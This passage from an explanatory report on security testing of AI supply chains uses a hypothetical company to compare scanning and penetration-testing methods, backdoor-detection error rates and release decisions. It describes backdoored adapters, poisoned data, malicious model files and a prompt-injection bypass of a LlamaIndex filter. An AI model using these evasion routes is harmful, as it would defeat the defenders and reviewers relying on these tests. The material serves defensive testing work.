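SCA needs a list of packages and versions, and it is the best measured of the three automated methods. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl et al., March 2026) tested five tools and databases on the same packages, which had 1,000 known vulnerability entries. The best, Trivy, found 96% of them, and the worst, Sonatype OSS Index, found 61%. On Python packages, which matter most for AI, the range was 69% to 95%. Dependency-Track scored lowest on Python although it found every entry for Java, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee good coverage for Larkfield.

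The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the tools received exact package names and versions instead of having to discover them. The reference answers came from a single database, OSV, so a correct report of a flaw missing from OSV would have counted as a false positive.

Results also depend on when a team runs SCA. *From Component Snapshots to Lifecycle Traces* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) counted 522 components during the build of Druid, an open-source Java project, but only 76 in the release. Of 173 known vulnerabilities that matched components at the build stage, 94 belonged to components that never reached the release. A team could give those 94 a low priority when assessing attacks on the finished product, but it can't ignore build components altogether, because a malicious one can steal secrets during the build, as LiteLLM's compromised scanner did.

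SCA can find only the flaws listed in its databases. These include flaws in the libraries that load models, such as the one in transformers that let a configuration file run code. DZone, a trade site, argues that SCA has no vulnerability database for model files in formats such as GGUF and Pickle, and this is mostly right. A newly poisoned model has no entry because nobody has reported it yet. Connectors are partly covered. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 entries in the public CVE catalogue that directly concerned open-source MCP servers, while Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 findings in a sample of 100 servers. The two studies chose their servers differently, but the gap suggests that most connector flaws are not yet in any database.

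### A conventional penetration test

A conventional penetration tester starts with the running application, some user accounts and an agreed scope. Unlike a scanner, the tester can combine several small weaknesses and work out what the application is supposed to forbid. At Larkfield, a good tester would probably notice that the connector's account can delete every bug report. The tester might also find a leaked key, use it to enter the model store, and discover that an ordinary engineer's account can overwrite the approved model.

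The coverage of a conventional test is limited by its scope and the tester's knowledge. A standard web application test doesn't examine a contractor's training data or check who owns a Hugging Face account. A tester who gets into the model store will report that an intruder could replace the model, but is unlikely to check whether the model already there has a backdoor.

The OWASP AI Exchange treats conventional penetration testing as one of three testing strategies. The second is to simulate attacks on the model itself. The third is performance validation, in which the team checks the model against a fixed set of questions and expected answers, partly to detect lasting changes from poisoning. Validation can reveal poisoning that affects everyday answers, but it will usually miss a backdoor.

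### Ten weaknesses at Larkfield

The matrix below compares the methods on ten weaknesses the assistant might have. "Finds" means competent use of the method should normally reveal the weakness. "May find" means the result depends on the details or on what the tester examines. "Misses" means the method doesn't look at the relevant evidence. An asterisk marks a rating based on tests in which researchers knew the right answers beforehand.

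| Weakness | SAST | DAST | SCA | Conventional penetration test | AI penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library with a known flaw | Misses | May find | Finds* | May find | Finds* |
| Leaked credential | May find | May find | Misses | May find | May find |
| Model file that runs malicious code | May find | Misses | Misses | May find | Finds* |
| Hostile chat template inside a GGUF file | Misses | Misses | Misses | May find | Finds |
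| Replaced model file | Misses | Misses | Misses | May find | Finds |
| Lapsed account name | Misses | Misses | Misses | May find | Finds |
| Poisoned dataset | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May find* |
| Backdoored adapter | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May find* |
| Connector with too many permissions | May find | May find | Misses | Finds | Finds |
| Update without a signature check | May find | Misses | Misses | May find | Finds |

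Only five of the 50 ratings are based on measurements. The other 45 are inferred from what each method takes as input, so a particular product or tester could do better or worse. The measured ratings also have limits. For example, scanners caught malicious Pickle files in benchmarks, but backdoor detection rates varied widely with the type of backdoor, and many of the tests used small models.

Some of the "may find" ratings refer to the weakness that lets an attack in. SAST can't read a malicious Pickle file, but it can flag the line of Larkfield's code that would load one. It can also flag code that downloads a model without pinning its version. Bandit raised 3,803 alerts for unsafe downloads on Hugging Face, so this is a common fault.

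Software composition analysis (SCA) misses the takeover of a lapsed package or model name because the name stays the same. It also misses expired web domains because no package list contains them. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), buying these domains can give someone control of part of a dataset.

The last column has an advantage by definition, because an AI penetration test borrows SCA, secret searches and access tests from conventional security and adds tests of model files, data and weights. Larkfield would therefore gain most from it in the rows where the conventional methods are weak. Those methods can find something in eight of the ten rows if the hired tester has a broad enough scope, but they would find neither the poisoned dataset nor the backdoored adapter.

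### Does AI need a separate discipline?

Conventional methods are a poor fit for AI, according to the February 2026 proposal for "AI supply-chain pentesting". Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) make this case in more detail in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. Reproducible builds can reveal tampering with ordinary software, but they don't work for training. Training a model twice produces different weights even with the same data and computers, because small differences in timing and rounding build up over millions of steps. A mismatched hash is therefore not proof of tampering, and repeating the training can't expose a backdoor.

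They also point out that ordinary software tends to fail with an error message that helps locate the fault, while a faulty AI system usually keeps giving plausible answers. Some dependencies don't appear in any package list. For example, an adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on, but no package manager enforces this. If Larkfield's engineer merged the adapter into a newer version of the base model, SCA would raise no alert.

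In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel similarly argue that static analysis and software inventories are ill-suited to finding backdoors in models. They wrote the paper for Trend Micro, a security company that sells protection for AI systems. Their real-world evidence is weaker than their technical argument. They cite a finding that 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face contained malicious code, but malicious code is different from a learned backdoor. Of the four kinds of incident they list, only one involves backdoored models, and in that one the attackers got in through vulnerable cloud registries. The others are a hijacked Python package, malicious code on Hugging Face, and prompt injection, in which text given to a model overrides its instructions.

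Some evidence suggests that most attacks on AI systems use old techniques. Invicti, which sells application security testing, says that many AI incidents still begin with exposed interfaces, broken logins, insecure packages or leaked secrets. Wang and colleagues collected 529 vulnerabilities from 75 language model projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024. Poor control of resources such as files and memory caused 45.7% of them, and failure to make untrusted input or output safe caused 25.1%. Security teams have dealt with both problems for decades. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in 2026 relied on stolen credentials and ordinary malware.

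Red Hat concludes that secure software development still applies in full and that the model's lifecycle adds another layer. Attackers can put something malicious in a model without breaking into the system that stores or runs it, although Red Hat argues that they have to break in first. For example, an attacker can publish a backdoored adapter under their own name or post a comment on a web page that a crawler later collects.

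Recorded incidents are also biased towards ordinary attacks. Stolen passwords get used and malware contacts strange addresses, so somebody eventually notices. If a backdoor occasionally makes an assistant write insecure code, that code could look like a normal mistake for years. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. Collections of software vulnerabilities, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would also leave out most learned backdoors.

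Conventional controls such as pinned versions, short-lived credentials and strict approval rules would have blocked much of the damage in the LiteLLM attacks. A routine SCA scan, which is a conventional test, would not have helped on the morning of the first attack because no database yet listed the malicious version. The incidents are a good reason to adopt basic security controls, but they are not evidence that a company can rely on its existing scanners.

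The claim that conventional methods are poorly suited to AI is right about training data and weights but exaggerated about everything else. Larkfield's existing security team can check packages, credentials and permissions, though it also needs to cover model files, templates and account names. The data and the adapter need specialists. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a way to limit the specialist work. A company can usually check steps such as saving and converting a model by repeating them, so only the training itself needs a different kind of assurance.

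### Repeatability, completeness, cost and skills

A rule-based scanner should give the same result for the same input. Mandl and colleagues ran their SCA tools twice on one day and got identical output. When they repeated the experiment later, some results differed because the vulnerability data had changed. Larkfield can make an SCA result reproducible by recording the date of the vulnerability database and the package versions.

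An attack on a model, by contrast, needs repeating, and the number of attempts depends on how rarely it works. Suppose an attack on the assistant works in 5% of attempts. A single attempt would miss it 95% of the time. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95, or 95%*

The OWASP AI Exchange also warns that a safety rule may hold in the first message of a conversation but fail by the tenth, so testers should try long conversations separately.

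Completeness is harder to define for a model than for a web application. If Larkfield's connector has 12 commands and three types of account, a tester can try every command from each account type in 36 tests. A tester can't try every prompt on the assistant, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens.

Nobody can try every input to a web form either, but a programmer can read the code and see that it treats all names under 100 characters alike, so a few examples can represent the rest. Nobody can yet divide a model's inputs into groups this reliably, and a single unusual word may change the answer. Testers instead use the minimum coverage set during planning, which might be 500 coding tasks, 20 attempts at each attack and three kinds of weight test. Meeting that target shows that the team did the agreed work, but not that it tried every dangerous input.

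*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares Snyk's conventional code analyser with several AI code reviewers on 20 ordinary applications. The analyser was much faster, averaging 24 seconds per application, while the comparable AI reviewers averaged about 7 to 27 minutes. It found flaws that all the AI reviewers missed, and the AI reviewers found logic errors and problems spanning several files that the analyser missed. Combining the analyser with one AI reviewer covered as much as all the comparable tools together. Snyk was testing its own product, and the applications were not AI supply chains, but the results support using both kinds of tool on Larkfield's connector.

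Tests of data and weights can cost far more than either. The tester may need to train reference models, generate thousands of answers on rented GPUs, or spend days reading examples. These costs grow with the size of the model and the dataset, whereas the cost of a conventional test depends mainly on the size of the application. A company on a small budget should run the cheap scans on everything and save the expensive tests for components that could do serious harm, such as the contractor's adapter.

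The work also requires an unusual mix of skills. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, a team testing AI agents needs expertise in both machine learning and attacking systems. A web tester may not know how to train a clean adapter for comparison, and a machine learning engineer may not think to try a cancelled key. Larkfield could pair a web tester with a machine learning engineer instead of looking for one person with both sets of skills.

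### Findings and repair rates

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of the two approaches. In a fair one, researchers would plant known weaknesses in several copies of an AI system, give some copies to conventional testers and others to AI penetration testers, and allow both groups the same time and access. The closest available evidence is data from companies that sell tests, which includes what testers reported but not what they missed.

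The largest set comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt, covers more than 16,500 of the company's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years.

| Measure | AI and language model tests | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that testers rated high risk | 32% | 12% across all tests |
| High-risk findings that organisations resolved | 38%, up from 21% the year before | 86% at a typical organisation |

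Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes the first row as showing that AI applications produce high-risk findings at 2.7 times the rate of conventional software. The figures are shares of findings, so they don't show that an AI application has a greater number of serious flaws. Suppose 3 of the 10 findings from a test of an AI application are high risk, compared with 4 of the 30 from a test of a website. The AI application has the higher share, 30% against 13%, but the website has more high-risk findings. Customers also choose which systems to test, and may pick the AI applications that worry them most.

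The 86% and 38% repair rates may not be calculated in the same way. The 86% describes a typical organisation, while the 38% appears to combine all high-risk findings from AI tests. Cobalt also says that two serious AI flaws remain open for each one fixed, but a 38% repair rate works out to about 1.6. Even so, the gap is large, and AI tests had the lowest repair rate of any test type. This may be because a company can correct its own web page in an afternoon but may have to wait for a supplier to retrain a model.

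Cobalt's figures cover AI applications in general and don't separate supply-chain weaknesses from problems such as prompt injection, but its survey of 450 security professionals gives some idea of how companies treat their suppliers. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 75% of organisations ranked third-party software as a top risk, yet 86% used vendors' tools without proof of security testing. One in five had experienced a security incident involving a language model in the previous year, and another 18% weren't sure whether they had.

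In an independent study, Wang and colleagues found that 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities they studied had a fix available. Of those fixes, 24 (8%) did not work properly and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In one case, the LlamaIndex library would run Python code that a model had written in response to a malicious prompt. The developers blocked code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names, but an attacker could get round this by writing code without underscores. An SCA tool that checked only the version number would have reported the original flaw as fixed, while a penetration tester who tried variations of the original attack could have found the way around the fix.

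## Reading the results and deciding on release

After testing, Larkfield has scanner output, a list of working exploits and perhaps a warning that the contractor's adapter contains a backdoor. Someone then has to decide whether the company's programmers can start using the assistant. How seriously to take the warning depends on the detector's true-positive rate, its false-positive rate, and how common backdoors are among similar models.

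### What a flag means

Bulut's review of weight changes included enough clean models to measure both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85.1%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor could be far lower than 85%, because if most models are clean, even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

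Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the detector checks 10,000 models. It flags about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones:

*chance that a flag is right = 85 ÷ (85 + 217) = 0.28, or 28%*

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, the share of models that have a backdoor, the general formula is:

*chance that a flag is right = (true-positive rate × b) ÷ (true-positive rate × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))*

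| Base rate | Backdoored models flagged, per 10,000 tested | Clean models flagged, per 10,000 tested | Chance that a flag is right | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 219 | 4% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 100 | 85 | 217 | 28% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10 | 851 | 197 | 81% | 1.7% |

Nobody knows the base rate of backdoors in published models, but Larkfield can estimate a range and check whether its decision would change within it. The range would be higher for an adapter from an unknown account than for a base model from a large developer.

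Benchmarks can hide this problem because researchers include so many malicious items. In the eBay scanner benchmark, more than half of the labelled file families were malicious, and 70 of ModelAudit's 130 flags (54%) were correct. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, about 0.1% of its flags would be correct, so a flagged file would be hardly more likely to be malicious than an unscanned one. Lan and colleagues warn against expecting the same share of correct flags in production.

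### What a clean result means

If one model in 100 is backdoored, about 15 of every 9,698 models that Bulut's detector passes would be backdoored. A clean result therefore lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.15%, but only for the kind of backdoor used in the main experiment, one that changes the address in web requests.

The detector found only 6 in 15 of the backdoors that added a web request, so a clean result would lower the risk of one to about 0.6%. The risk of a backdoor that changed a single character would stay at about 1%, because the detector never found that kind. The tester should therefore write "no sign of a backdoor that redirects web requests" rather than "no backdoor".

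A clean result from this detector would be worthless for Larkfield's adapter, because it missed every backdoored adapter. The output comparison flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones. These rates are close to those behind the table, so a flag would be right about 29% of the time if one in 100 adapters were backdoored.

Error rates may not carry over to a different model. With the same threshold, Bulut's simple script for reading the weight summary wrongly flagged 8% of clean models with 270 million parameters and 63% (17 of 27) of those with one billion.

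### Why "no verdict" is not "clean"

A summary that gives only the number of flags makes every item without a verdict look clean. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, 102 of 103 public models had no verdict and would have looked clean.

An unfinished scan can be a warning sign. In the eBay benchmark, ModelScan failed to finish 48 of 70 malicious families (69%) but only 20 of 65 benign ones (31%). If one file in 100 were malicious, then at those rates about 2.2% of files with unfinished scans would be malicious, more than double the 1% rate among all files. The researchers built the benchmark files for the test, so the ratio may not hold for ordinary files. Still, an attacker has reason to make a file that scanners can't read, so an unfinished scan is one more reason to keep the file in quarantine.

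Larkfield could use Lan and colleagues' six labels for scanner results: detected, clean, not applicable, incomplete, scanner error, and a finding unrelated to security. Only "clean" should count towards approval.

### What small samples allow

Bulut's small trial on a larger model had a perfect score, with nine detections out of nine and no false alarms, but it included only 27 clean models. If the true false-positive rate were 10.5%, the chance of no false alarms would be:

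*(1 − 0.105)²⁷ = 0.05, or 5%*

The test raised no false alarms on 27 clean models, so the upper 95% limit on the false-positive rate is about 11%. When there are no false alarms, dividing three by the number of clean models gives almost the same answer (3 ÷ 27 = 11%). Nine detections out of nine are compatible with a true-positive rate as low as 72%. If both rates were at those limits and the base rate were one in 100, a flag would be correct about 6% of the time.

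The main experiment made more mistakes but provides better evidence. Its published rates are at least 73% for true positives and at most 4.07% for false positives. Even at those limits, a flag would be right about 15% of the time.

A tester would need about 300 clean models, with no false alarms, to show that a test's false-positive rate is below 1%. If Larkfield trained ten clean adapters and a test flagged none of them, the test's false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%. Ten adapters can therefore expose a badly unsuitable test but can't establish that a test is accurate. These limits account only for chance, not for differences between a researcher's models and Larkfield's, such as training settings.

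Larkfield should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date to meet may be tempted to move the threshold. Bulut set a limit in advance of nine false alarms among the 320 clean models.

### Combining tests

Running Bulut's detector again on a model it has flagged adds almost nothing. After a second flag, the chance of a backdoor stays close to 28%, whereas it would rise to 94% if the two results were independent. When Bulut had 31 weight summaries reviewed a second time, every verdict stayed the same. Of the seven clean models that GPT-6 Astra had wrongly flagged, five were flagged again when the instructions allowed a change of address.

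Clean results from two tests are also weaker evidence if both tests miss the same backdoors. If each test misses 20% of backdoors for unrelated reasons, only 4% will get past both. If both miss the same 20%, such as backdoors with no fixed output, the second test catches nothing the first one missed.

Tests that use different evidence can catch what the others miss. Bulut's weight review missed seven of the 47 backdoored models. The output comparison missed one, which the weight review had caught, so together they caught all 47.

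Adding tests also increases false alarms. If two independent tests each wrongly flag 2.2% of clean models, about 4.4% of clean models will get at least one false alarm. Before adding a test, the tester should list the backdoors that each existing test would miss and choose a new test that can detect some of them.

### Checking the testers

Larkfield can extend the marked-record exercise from its training data to the whole system, planting harmless weaknesses to estimate how much its testers miss. Software engineers call this error seeding, and the results might look like this:

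| Planted weakness | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Working decoy keys in old files and logs | 5 | 5 |
| Packages with known flaws | 4 | 4 |
| Altered model files and chat templates | 5 | 4 |
| Adapters with a hidden rule | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

Suppose the testers also find seven real weaknesses. If real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated total is:

*7 × 20 ÷ 14 = 10*

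This suggests the testers missed three. The estimate is rough because finding 14 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 46% to 88%. The real total could therefore be about 8 to 15.

The overall rate of 70% also combines two very different detection rates. The testers found 13 of the 14 weaknesses in files, packages and keys, but only one of the six backdoored adapters. If they found no real backdoors, the formula would give an estimate of zero, however low their detection rate. Bayes' rule is more useful here. With a detection rate of one in six, finding nothing lowers the risk of a backdoor only from a base rate of 1% to 0.83%.

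Choosing realistic weaknesses to plant is hard. Bulut designed the weight summary with one kind of backdoor in mind, then asked a different language model to suggest others. GPT-6 Astra caught only 2 of the 16 resulting harmful models, a far lower rate than for the original kind. Larkfield should therefore ask someone who didn't design the tests to choose which weaknesses to plant.

That person also has to confirm that each planted weakness works, because it would be unfair to mark a tester down for missing a backdoor that isn't there. Bulut trained 64 models with the suggested rules, but only 29 learned them well enough to pass a behaviour check.

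A harmless weakness can produce a misleading score too. GPT-6 Astra had instructions to flag only changes relevant to security, and it flagged none of 16 models with harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable. In four of those reviews, its main finding still concerned the harmless rule. Larkfield should plant weaknesses that look dangerous but can't cause damage. For example, a hidden rule could send requests to an address ending in ".invalid", which nobody can register. The exercise should also include some unaltered files and adapters so Larkfield can count false reports.

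### What a usable report contains

A good report lets someone who was not involved repeat the tests and see what they left out.

| Entry | What Larkfield's report might record |
|---|---|
| Versions and hashes | The exact base model, adapter, GGUF file, connector, packages and system prompt, and the version of each testing tool |
| Access | The testers had the weights and the base model but not the contractor's training data |
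| Tests run | The settings, known error rates and outcome of each test |
| Tests not run | Nobody checked the adapter's training data for poisoning |
| Evidence | Steps to reproduce each finding, raw output, and the number of successes and attempts, such as 3 of 60 |
| Severity | What an attacker would need, what harm would follow and whether Larkfield could undo it |
| Expiry | The changes and the date after which the results no longer apply |

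Lan and colleagues set a good example by publishing the hashes of their test files, the scanner versions and the raw output of all 510 scans. They did not keep details of the computer's processor or memory, so their timings are hard to compare with anyone else's. If a commercial language model reviewed the evidence, the report should name the model and give the date of the review, because the provider may later change the model.

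For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends basing severity on how much the agent can do by itself, whether the effects last into later sessions, whether they spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse them. It also warns against dismissing a serious outcome only because it was rare in testing. If an attack on the connector works in 3 of 60 attempts, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed.

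The expiry entry should list the events that already call for a retest, such as a changed file or new scanner rules, along with newly published attacks and changes to prompts or permissions. It should also include a fixed date, so that the model is retested even if nobody notices a change.

### Choosing what to do after a finding

Before acting on a flag, the tester should check any specific claim that came with it. In Bulut's study, every correct detection described the real change, but most false alarms named an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", as the supposed replacement for part of an address. The tester can look for the claimed change in the model's output probabilities, which takes much less time than finding a new contractor.

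If the doubt remains, a simple comparison of costs can help. Suppose replacing the adapter would cost $20,000 and releasing a backdoored one would cost $500,000:

*break-even risk = 20,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.04, or 4%*

At a base rate of one in 100, the risk after a flag is 28%, so Larkfield should replace the adapter. At one in 1,000, the risk is about 4% and the choice is close. The cost of a breach is usually a guess, so Larkfield should repeat the calculation with higher and lower figures.

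Replacement is the best choice for a file that contains malicious code, because Larkfield has no reason to trust anything else from the same source. It also makes sense for a suspicious adapter if another contractor can supply a new one, or if the base model is good enough without an adapter. The replacement needs its own tests.

Retraining is sensible when the tester has found the cause and Larkfield can get the training data. The contractor should remove the bad examples and start again from the clean base model, since a backdoor can survive further training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest pruning (removing some weights), compression and fine-tuning to disrupt hidden malware and some poisoning, often with some loss of performance. If nobody has found the trigger, Larkfield can't easily tell whether any of these worked, so replacing the model is safer.

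Isolation suits a component that Larkfield needs and whose harm depends on what it can access. For example, if the connector has a flaw that its developer hasn't fixed, Larkfield can limit the connector to read-only access to the bug tracker. Isolation does little against a backdoor that makes the assistant write insecure code, because that code is meant to go into Larkfield's products, and programmers would have to catch every planted flaw in review.

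Accepting the risk is reasonable when the possible harm is small or no better component exists. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks companies that use a poorly documented or poorly secured component to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with users. Larkfield could follow this procedure for the base model, whose training data it can't inspect. A named manager should approve the decision and set a date to review it.

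After any repair, the tester repeats the original attack and some variations on it. The UK code also advises companies to make sure they can restore a known good state, so Larkfield should keep the last approved version ready in case a problem appears after release.

### What current rules require

The EU AI Act covers some of this work, but mainly for two groups. One is the providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires these systems to have suitable cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. The article doesn't specifically require a penetration test.

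These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws.

The other group is providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their duties include conducting and documenting adversarial testing and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, confirms that the 2026 changes did not delay them.

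Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering.

Larkfield's coding assistant would probably fall outside both groups. The developer of its base model might have duties under Article 55, but Larkfield shouldn't treat that as evidence that its own copy or the adapter is safe.

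The joint government guidance is voluntary. In it, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to assess security tools themselves before relying on them and to test each new model version. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes separate guidance on what an AIBOM should contain. This guidance is also voluntary, though the law firm says it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the AI Act.

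The UK code is voluntary too, but it is more specific about testing. Companies that follow it must test a system before deployment and rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use. It recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The UK government planned to use the code as the basis for an international standard, and in January 2026 the European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Larkfield could make either document's requirements binding on the contractor by writing them into their next contract.
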